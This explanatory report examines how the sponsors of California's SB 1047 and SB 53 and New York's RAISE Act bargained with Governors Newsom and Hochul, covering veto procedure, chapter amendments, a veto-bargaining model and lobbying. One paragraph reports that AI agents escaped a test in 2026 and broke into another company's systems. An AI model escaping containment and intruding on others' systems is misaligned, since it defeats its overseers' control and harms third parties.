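# How the sponsors of frontier AI bills bargained with Governors Newsom and Hochul

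## How a sponsor and a governor bargain over a bill

In 2024 and 2025 Democratic legislators in California and New York passed three bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each bill then went to a Democratic governor, who could sign or veto it. That choice involves a good deal of bargaining, mostly between the governor and the bill's sponsor, the legislator who introduces the bill and negotiates over it (called the "author" in California).

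Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored both California bills. He had to win over Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019.

In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn sponsored the same bill in their two chambers. Kathy Hochul has been governor since 2021.

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

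SB 53, Wiener's narrower second attempt, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how they deal with severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of it with text from California's law.

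SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both place the heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that the New York bill originally used a computing cost of more than $100 million for the model itself instead of the revenue threshold. A company that spent that much on a model but had little revenue would have met the original test but not the new one.

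States legislate on these models largely because Congress has not. Hochul gave that reason in WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence*, saying that without leadership from Washington, it falls to the states to lead. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI-related state bills and more than 100 new laws in 2025. California has a further reason to legislate because most of the major developers are there.

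### California: the text is final before the governor acts

Legislators can amend a California bill many times, and the governor's staff can ask for changes, until the Senate and the Assembly have passed the same text. Clerks then prepare the official copy and present it to the governor. He can sign it, veto it, or let it become law without his signature, according to Capitol Weekly's *How much time does the California governor have to act on bills?* He cannot edit a policy bill, although Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution, in Justia's *California Constitution*, lets him reduce or strike individual items of spending.

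California's governor normally has 12 days to sign or veto a bill, counted from when it reaches him rather than when it passes. He gets longer for bills passed in the final days of a session, as contested bills tend to be. In an even-numbered year, as with SB 1047, the houses can pass almost nothing from 1 September on, and the governor has until 30 September to act on the bills they sent him. In an odd-numbered year, as with SB 53, he has 30 days from the start of the legislative recess. If he misses the deadline, the bill becomes law, so he cannot block it by doing nothing.

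The Legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the full membership of each house vote to pass the bill again. That takes 54 of the 80 members of the Assembly and 27 of the 40 members of the Senate, according to NBC Bay Area. The Legislature has 60 calendar days to act, not counting joint recesses, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About Governor’s Actions on Bills*. The constitution also exempts vetoed bills from the 1 September cut-off, so an override in the autumn is possible in theory.

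California legislators last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979, when they passed AB 580, which restricted the sale of insurance by bank holding companies. *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024) lists one later override, in February 1980, but it restored a single item of spending. Dayen (2023) counted more than 8,700 vetoes since 1980 without a successful override, even though Democrats won two-thirds of both houses in 2012.

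Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, and CalMatters (2024) found that about 90% of them had passed with more than two-thirds of legislators in favour, enough to override him if they had voted the same way again. But legislators almost never try to override a veto, and the Los Angeles Times' *Once California’s governor vetoes a bill, lawmakers almost never challenge the decision* (2018) quotes a Sacramento saying, "The governor bats last." Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributes this reluctance to party loyalty and self-protection. A legislator who humiliates the governor over one bill will need his signature on others the next year.

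A California sponsor therefore has to do nearly all the bargaining before the final vote. Afterwards she can still lobby the governor, but she can no longer offer to change the bill's wording. If he vetoes it, she has to introduce a new bill, usually the next year.

### New York: the governor can reopen the text

New York's constitution looks much like California's on this point. Article IV, section 7 (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*) gives the governor ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill after she receives it. If she does nothing, the bill becomes law, unless the Legislature's adjournment prevents her from returning it. In that case, it becomes law only if she signs it within 30 days after the final adjournment.

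Albany differs by long-standing custom. The Legislature passes hundreds of bills as its session ends in June, but it waits to send each one until the governor "calls up" the bill, and the ten days begin only then. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) points out that the Legislature legally controls the timing, but also shows Hochul's office asking for sensitive bills in December. A governor can therefore have six months to act on a bill instead of ten days. Near the end of 2025, Hochul called up more than 100 bills, nearly all with a deadline of Friday, 19 December, according to City & State's *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025). WAMC counted 73 signatures and 49 vetoes as that week closed.

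The bargaining takes place in those months and, above all, in those last days. Besides signing or vetoing, the governor can agree to sign if the Legislature promises to change the new law afterwards. The second bill, which makes the change, is the chapter amendment. It usually comes about like this:

1. The governor's staff tell the sponsors and the leaders of both chambers what she wants changed. They may send a redline, a marked-up version of the passed bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported one for the RAISE Act.
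2. The two sides negotiate in private, against the ten-day clock once the governor has the bill.
3. If they agree, the governor signs the bill exactly as it passed and issues an approval memorandum that outlines the agreed changes.
4. In the new year the original sponsors usually introduce the chapter amendment. Both chambers pass it, and the governor signs that too.

Most chapter amendments pass between January and March, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government. Until an amendment passes, the original text is the law. As far as the group knows, only an informal agreement binds anyone to the deal, but it knows of no case in which legislators got the governor's signature and then failed to pass the amendment. When Democrats took the state Senate from Republicans in 2019, they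 even passed six amendments to bills from the previous Legislature. Legislators most likely keep their promises because the governor will decide on several hundred more bills the following December.

Some of these amendments only fix a wrong cross-reference, but others remove a bill's central provision. In 2023 the Legislature passed the LLC Transparency Act, which would have created a public database of the people who own limited liability companies. A real estate lobbying group objected that the database could lead to identity theft, although the bill already let owners with privacy concerns apply for a waiver. Hochul's office got the public database removed, so that only law enforcement and regulators would see the names. Reinvent Albany told Bragg and Mellins that it would have preferred a veto, because the public would have understood what happened.

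Hochul has used the device more than any governor before her. By January 2024 she had amended about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice the rate of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) reports that 856 bills passed that year and that she vetoed or amended 228 of them. Of those, she vetoed 140, which leaves 88 amended bills, or roughly one in ten of those passed. The article notes that she had vetoed less and negotiated more the year before. None of these figures separates corrected typos from rewrites, so a sponsor cannot use them to estimate how likely a drastic redline is.

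The main complaint is secrecy. The talks are closed to the public, and the approval memorandum sometimes leaves out specifics, so outsiders may not see the terms until legislators introduce the amendment in January. Judith Enck, who advised two earlier governors on the environment, told Bragg and Mellins that the practice had pushed the process further "into the shadows" and that Hochul's staff use it only to weaken bills. A change in Albany's balance of power probably explains part of the practice's growth. A Republican Senate stopped bills that business disliked for most of the half-century before 2019, and since then companies have had to take their objections to the governor.

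Hochul responds that she uses chapter amendments out of respect for the Legislature, and that she would happily negotiate earlier if members did not pass 500 bills in little more than a week. Her argument has some merit. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, pointed out that the governor's staff could waste a great deal of time negotiating over bills that never pass. Sponsors often accept the amendments. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who sponsored the LLC bill in the Senate, called an amendment preferable to a veto because it moves the issue forward and a sponsor can come back later for the rest. Advocates are less sure that the rest can be won later, because they find it hard to rouse anyone over what was cut from a bill that newspapers have already reported as law.

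A sponsor who refuses the deal can in theory seek an override, which takes two-thirds of the members elected to each house, or 42 of 63 senators and 100 of 150 Assembly members. Democrats had held that many seats for three sessions when Bragg and Mellins wrote, but had never used them to override a veto. In 2025 Hochul vetoed some 60 bills that had passed unanimously, and New York Focus still told its readers not to expect an override. Gottfried explained that whoever is governor has "bigger bombs than we in the legislature do". The most powerful is the state budget, which the governor dominates and which legislators start negotiating just after the December vetoes. Those vetoes also arrive when members are out of session. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group suggested passing contested bills in January or February and delivering them immediately, so that members would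 still be in session to respond to a veto.

### A model of the bargaining

Political scientists usually analyse vetoes as take-it-or-leave-it offers. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) introduced the idea in a model of local referendums on school budgets. An official proposes a level of spending, and voters can approve or reject it but cannot propose another. If they reject it, they get a fallback, which might be last year's budget or no money at all. The official can therefore push spending well above what the typical voter wants, as long as that voter still prefers it to the fallback, and can push it higher when the fallback is worse.

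The political scientist Cameron applied this reasoning to presidents who face a hostile Congress in *Veto Bargaining*, and *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) sets out the mathematics. Suppose each side judges a law only by its distance from the law it would like best, and the executive's ideal, p, is above the status quo, q. The executive will then sign anything between q and 2p − q, because a law at 2p − q is as far above p as the status quo is below it.

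In a hypothetical example, AI laws fall on a scale of strictness where having no law is 0. The governor's ideal is 3 and the sponsor's is 8.

If the Legislature makes the final offer, the governor will accept any bill up to 6 (2 × 3 − 0). A law at 6 is three steps stricter than she likes, and having no law is three steps more lenient than she likes, so she is indifferent between them. The model assumes that she signs in that case. The sponsor, who wants 8, therefore passes a bill at 6, and the governor signs it.

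If the governor makes the final offer, she proposes 3. The sponsor accepts because 3 is five steps from the sponsor's ideal, while having no law would be eight steps away.

Both sides have the same preferences in the two cases, so the three-step difference, half of what the sponsor could otherwise have had, comes entirely from who has the right to propose the final text. California's procedure resembles the first case, and New York's redline resembles the second. The result also depends on the fallback. If a weak law at 1 were already in force, the ceiling in the first case would drop from 6 to 5, because the governor would have less to lose by refusing.

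The governor can hold out for 3, her ideal, only if the alternative is no law, but in New York a sponsor who rejects her redline leaves her with the bill the Legislature passed, which she can sign or veto. If that bill is at 8, signing it leaves her five steps from her ideal and vetoing it leaves her three, so her veto threat is credible and the sponsor should settle. If the bill is at 5, signing leaves her two steps away and a veto still leaves her three, so a sponsor who knew this could reject the redline and wait for her signature. In this model, a moderate bill is harder for the governor to rewrite than an ambitious one, provided the sponsor has read her correctly and is willing to risk waiting.

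Bargaining over hundreds of bills may strengthen the governor's veto threat. Cameron and McCarty describe models in which an executive vetoes a tolerable bill to look tougher in the next negotiation.

#### When a veto costs the governor something

So far the governor has cared only about the law. Suppose that a veto also hurts her with voters, and that the damage is worth one step on the scale. She will now sign anything up to 7. If the damage is worth two steps, she will sign an 8, which is everything the sponsor wants. If signing would instead anger donors or an industry she wants to keep in the state, and that damage is worth one step, her limit drops to 5. Much of what sponsors and lobbyists do in public, such as publishing opinion polls and open letters, makes sense as an attempt to change how much a veto or a signature would hurt her.

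Cameron and McCarty report that presidents' approval ratings fell after what they call blame-game vetoes, where Congress sends over a popular bill because it expects a veto and wants voters to notice. That tactic belongs mostly to divided government, however. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron describes the opposing party as the one that prepares the "veto bait". Democratic sponsors have less to gain from embarrassing a Democratic governor, and may need the governor's help later. New York's procedure also gives the governor a way to shift the blame. Once she has offered a chapter amendment, she can say that the Legislature refused to compromise, as Hochul did after two of her vetoes of the Grieving Families Act, a bill on damages for wrongful death.

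#### When the sponsor misjudges the governor

In the model, vetoes happen when the proposer misjudges what the governor will accept. If every player knew what the others wanted, legislators would not bother to pass a bill they knew she would veto. In the earlier case, where the Legislature has the last word, a governor whose ideal is 2 has a ceiling of 4. If the sponsor believes the ceiling is 6 and passes a bill at 6, the governor vetoes it and the result is 0.

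A sponsor who is unsure of the governor's ideal has to choose between the safe bill and the bold one. The safe bill, at 4, is sure to be signed and is four steps from the sponsor's ideal. The bold bill, at 6, leaves the sponsor two steps away if the governor's ideal is 3, but eight steps away if it is 2, because she vetoes the bill and there is no law. The bold bill brings the sponsor closer on average when the chance that the governor's ideal is 2 is below one in three, so a sponsor can sensibly pass a bill that ends up vetoed.

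Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron. Hochul vetoed 16% in 2025, even though her own party controlled both chambers. Legislators may badly misjudge what she will sign, but some must also pass bills knowing she will veto them, since the Grieving Families Act has now failed four times. She also blamed about half of the year's vetoes on costs outside the budget. The models therefore fit Albany less well than they fit Washington, where researchers have mostly tested them.

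A governor can reduce the uncertainty by saying early what she would veto, but she has a reason to exaggerate. A governor whose ideal is 3 would like the sponsor to think it is 2, because she prefers a bill at 4 to one at 6. Legislators know this, but in the model they still make concessions after a threat, because some threats are genuine and they cannot tell which.

A veto is more convincing than a threat. After losing the first bill, the sponsor can conclude that the governor's ideal is 2 and come back with a bill at 4. But a governor who expects this may veto a bill she would otherwise sign. If such a governor's ideal is 3 and the bill is at 5, signing leaves her two steps from what she wants. A veto leaves her one step away if the sponsor returns with a bill at 4, and three steps away if the sponsor gives up. She does better to veto if she thinks the chance of a second bill is above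 one half.

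## SB 1047: concessions in the Legislature, then Newsom's veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. Three advocacy groups formally backed it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly over the summer, and both houses passed it at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, one day before his deadline.

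### What the final bill required

SB 1047 put its main duties on the companies that train the largest models, regardless of how anyone later used them. The version the California Legislature sent to Newsom, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

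Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. The framework had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer then had to publish the framework, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and follow it as written.

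Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm done with information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable such a harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.

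From January 2026, each developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and could not punish employees who took their concerns to the state. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

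The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the cost test, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court for an injunction over any violation, even if nobody had been hurt. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its safety framework was, including how it compared with those of similar developers.

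A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the agency's thresholds, auditing rules and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the board's executive officer, giving Newsom and his successors a good deal of control over how strict the rules became after 2026. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, if the Legislature later funded it.

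### What Wiener gave up, and to whom

An early version passed the Senate in May by 32 votes to 1, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. Opposition grew once the bill was in the Assembly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August.

The largest changes came on 15 August, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill along party lines. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state and changed the legal safety standard for developers. He also gave up the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. Some observers thought the changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it.

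He also cut back the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. KQED's *California Blinks* said this eliminated lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, which overstates the concession because the final text still allowed injunctions, as well as penalties for an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener made many of these changes at the request of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude, which had sent a "support if amended" letter some weeks before the committee vote. Anthropic objected mainly that the Frontier Model Division would issue prescriptive guidance and the state would punish companies for departing from it before anything had gone wrong, even though nobody yet knew what the best safety practices were. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company judged the amended bill to be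 about halfway between the original and what it had proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

Wiener kept some provisions that the company wanted changed: the identity checks on customers of computing clusters, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the broad protection for whistleblowers. The amended bill gave some of the abolished division's powers to the Government Operations Agency, which could issue binding rules for auditors. Amodei worried that auditors and the agency might together bring back some of the early enforcement that Wiener had removed.

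Wiener told KQED that he had also met the bill's most vocal opponents, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, several Stanford professors and the large technology companies. He said he had made significant changes in response to constructive criticism from individuals and businesses. He appears to have made no concessions to Newsom. According to Wiener, the governor's office did not engage with his office while the bill was moving through the Legislature.

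That is Wiener's account, and he had an interest in making the veto look as if it came without warning. But Newsom did not claim in his veto message to have asked for any change, and he would have had good reason to mention it if he had asked and been refused. Wiener seems to have spent the summer bargaining with companies and a committee without learning what Newsom would accept. Newsom lost little by staying silent, because others were already getting the bill cut back.

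Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated" the danger of needless burdens until very late in the process. Wiener made his largest cuts with just over two weeks left to pass the bill, when many of its opponents had already made up their minds.

### The pressure on Newsom

On the day the committee approved the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom asking him to veto it, a step that GovTech called unusual. Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

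In their letter, summarised in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), the members objected that methods for measuring AI risks were still at an early stage. They also complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored harms people were already suffering, such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. They were especially worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do with them.

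The members had written too early to take account of the committee's changes. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, with a copy to Newsom. They praised the amendments, especially the new public reporting, and said they would support the whistleblower protections and CalCompute as standalone measures, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill. They pointed out that Californians could download an open model published in another state. This is a fair warning about enforcement, but the bill defined a developer by what it had trained and made no exception for companies based elsewhere. Rivas voted for the bill.

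In August, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, published her own open letter opposing the bill. KQED quoted her as calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico had reported a suspicion that she was trying to damage Wiener because he might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this on a radio programme, saying that her opposition had nothing to do with elections, according to KQED.

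Most large AI companies also opposed the bill. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a less attractive place to develop AI, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead and warned that businesses might leave California, Fortune (2024) reported. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on state lobbying in the first half of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That total also covers dozens of other policies, so it doesn't show how much they spent on SB 1047.

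Business groups wrote to the governor. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. A coalition letter published by NetChoice, *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), credited Wiener with amending the bill in good faith but found no amendment sufficient, because the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, supported regulating AI but feared that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after somebody else modified it.

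Anthropic came closest to breaking with the industry's opposition to the bill. Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He valued the requirement that every large developer adopt a safety framework and be truthful about it, since some companies still had no framework and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. He also expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. But he spent much of the letter on the bill's remaining faults, which gave a governor inclined to veto plenty to cite, and he did not ask Newsom to sign.

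The bill had more supporters outside the industry than within it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed it, as did former OpenAI employees who had become whistleblowers. LAist listed Elon Musk among the supporters. The Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions backed it, along with more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. The bill's backers counted over 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, and Wiener cited polls that showed broad public support. This support could make a veto more embarrassing for Newsom, but the supporters had much less to lose from a veto than the companies did from the bill becoming law.

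The bill formally reached Newsom on 9 September. That month he publicly worried about its "chilling effect". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, interpreted this in his newsletter, TheZvi, as a concern about small developers. A few days before the veto, Newsom said that the bill had "created its own weather system". Neither comment committed him to a veto, but both should have worried Wiener, who by then could no longer change the text. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills by the end of the month, on subjects such as deepfakes and data transparency, so he could reject the most ambitious bill without appearing to oppose all AI regulation.

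### The veto message and Wiener's answers

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom began by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He accepted much of Wiener's case but objected to the way this bill worked. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. On that last point he disagreed with OpenAI and Lofgren. He did not mention open-source models, although they had been central to the opposition.

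Wiener responded in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that Newsom thought the bill both too weak and too strong. He did not answer every objection individually, so the best answer to some of them is in the bill itself.

#### Size as a measure of risk

Newsom doubted that a model's cost and the computing power behind it were the right tests for deciding which models the bill should cover. He wrote that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Wiener's only direct answer was that it was contradictory to fault the bill for covering too little while also fearing for innovation.

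The bill partly met this objection by having the agency reset the computing threshold every year based on which models had proved dangerous. But the $100 million floor would have stayed, so a biology model that cost $5 million to train would have been outside the law even if the agency thought it could help someone make a weapon.

Wiener could have fixed this with a short amendment that let the agency add cheaper models if it found them dangerous. The amendment would probably have lost him support, since he had repeatedly reassured start-ups that the bill did not apply to them. There is also little reason to think it would have won Newsom over. Mowshowitz argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to draw a veto, and quoted Michael Cohen, another critic of Newsom's veto, who pointed out that Newsom could have asked Wiener's office for a broader bill at any time.

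#### A false sense of security

Newsom's second objection followed from the first. He wrote that regulating only the largest models might lead the public to believe the technology was under control when it was not. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions, and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises.

Wiener has the stronger argument here. A partial law is worse than no law only if it makes people too complacent to regulate the rest, and if that failure does more harm than the partial law prevents. Newsom offered no evidence of either. Newsom's argument would also count against the narrower AI bills he had just signed, each of which dealt with only one risk. An amendment extending the bill to dangerous small models would have answered this objection too.

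#### How people use the model

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Considering how a system is used is sensible for many AI risks, since a small model that helps run an electricity grid can do more damage than a large one that answers customers' questions.

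Regulating models by how they are used works less well for the harms in SB 1047. The same large model that answers customers' questions in one office might help someone else plan a cyberattack, and its developer usually cannot know in advance who will use it for what. Wiener had based the bill on what a model could do, regardless of its eventual use. Mowshowitz explained, though Wiener's statement did not, that the bill restricted no particular function and addressed only whether the model was safe to release.

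Wiener could not have met this objection with an amendment. He would have needed a different bill, with rules for the hospitals, utilities and other organisations that use AI instead of duties on developers.

The objection was probably not decisive, however. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, uses the same computing threshold and also puts its duties on developers, regardless of how customers use the models. It seems more likely that he could accept regulation by size when the duties were lighter than that he had changed his mind since 2024 about whether such a law could protect the public.

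#### The lack of empirical analysis

Newsom's last complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of what models can do and how fast they are improving. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it.

This did not quite answer the point, because experts can still write a law without first publishing the kind of study Newsom wanted. Lofgren and Eshoo had raised much the same concern in August. Lofgren repeated it in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats, in which she welcomed the veto and asked for rules based on "empirical data". Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but thought a flexible law would push companies to do the missing research, because they would have to write safety frameworks whose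 quality a court could later examine.

Wiener could have met part of this objection by delaying the main duties until the state had published a study, but he could not have produced the study before the session ended. Newsom could commission one, and when he announced the veto he named several academics who would help him develop guardrails for AI. Of Newsom's four objections, this one gave him the best reason to wait another year, and Wiener could do the least about it on his own.

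New evidence came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. His case is reasonable, because the bill counted a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, as a possible safety incident. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. Lofgren and Khanna both said they did not regret opposing the bill.

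#### Why Newsom may have vetoed it

Critics thought Newsom's written reasons were a pretext. Mowshowitz suggested that Newsom was worried about the effect on the industry, had given in to its lobbying, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI companies, told KQED that they had become too rich and powerful for most politicians to confront. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, publicly thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over what he called "doomerism".

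Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, offered a less sinister explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, he said, and Newsom may have heard so many warnings that a veto seemed safer. That explanation fits the record at least as well, and it would also explain why Wiener's concessions did so little to persuade Newsom. They reduced the burden on companies without giving him a way to check which of the remaining warnings were true.

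### The votes, and why nobody tried to override the veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final text the next day. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the votes at the time as 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the Senate (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Later records differ by a vote. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly votes in favour, and a copy of the Wikipedia article of the same name gives 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Members probably changed or added their votes after the roll call.

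| | Announced at the time | Later record | Votes needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly (80 seats) | 49–15 | 48–16 | 54 |
| Senate (40 seats) | 29–9 | 30–9 | 27 |

By either tally, the Senate had enough votes to override Newsom, but the Assembly was five or six short. That left SB 1047 in a weaker position than most of the bills he vetoed that year. Sixteen Assembly members had not voted either way. Wiener would have needed to persuade about a third of them to defy the governor, while keeping everyone who had already voted yes.

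The timing was also bad, because legislators had finished their regular work at the end of August and were five weeks from an election for every Assembly seat when Newsom acted. FastDemocracy's last entry for the bill, dated 29 September, lists the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate.

Wiener had his own reasons not to contest the veto further. He chaired the Senate Budget Committee, and any second AI safety bill would need Newsom's signature. In his statement on the veto, he said he looked forward to engaging with Newsom's working group the following year. He later told KQED that he respected the decision but disagreed with it, and that the Legislature was now on record as willing to deal with catastrophic AI risks.

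## Newsom's expert working group and Wiener's wait for its report

Newsom announced his veto of SB 1047 and his new group of experts in the same press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). He had faulted the bill for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, and he asked three academics to supply one. They would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific study of frontier models, their likely development and their risks. Newsom also promised to keep working with the Legislature on the subject in its next session.

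### The group's leaders and its independence

Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and Chayes is dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank.

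Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Chayes and Cuéllar do not seem to have taken a public position on the bill. In their statements on the day of the veto, Chayes stressed "a robust innovation economy" and Cuéllar spoke of enormous benefits and real risks. The bill's supporters had some reason to expect an unsympathetic report.

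The people around the three leaders held more varied views. Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, reviewed the group's draft, and the writers took most of their summary of AI's risks from an international scientific report he had led.

Newsom chose the group's leaders and set its question, and Stanford and Berkeley already had a partnership with him under a 2023 executive order on AI. But none of the 23 people credited with the final report came from his office. They all worked at Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, and they wrote as individual scholars rather than on behalf of their institutions. The group was therefore independent in what it wrote, even though Newsom had set it up. It had no formal power, so Newsom and the Legislature could ignore its advice.

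On 11 December 2024 the group's leaders published a timetable (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). They expected to share a draft in the first quarter of 2025 and give the governor and the Legislature a final report by the summer. Wiener could now plan his next bill around those dates.

### Wiener's narrow bill

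Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, less than four weeks later, as a placeholder that imposed no duties. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) declared only an intention to set safeguards for frontier models and build the state's capacity to use AI. It said these measures might include findings from the working group, which had not yet published any.

In February he gave the bill some content by reviving two parts of SB 1047. *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (AGORA, 2025) protected employees of any developer that had trained a model using at least $100 million of computing. They could report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with the power to investigate if they reasonably believed that the developer's activities posed a critical risk, or that it had made misleading statements about how it managed one. A critical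 risk meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control.

Developers would also have to provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and send monthly updates to the person who raised them. If an employee sued over retaliation and showed that her disclosure had contributed to it, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

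The other part revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. A 14-member consortium would plan it and report by January 2027, but only if the Legislature provided the money.

This version did not require developers to write a safety framework, test a model, hire an auditor or report an incident. An employee could expose a company's false statement about safety, but the company had no duty to make any statements about safety. MultiState reported that some AI safety advocates were disappointed that Wiener had left out the reporting and auditing rules. Three advocacy groups still sponsored the bill: Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both backed SB 1047, and the new Secure AI Project.

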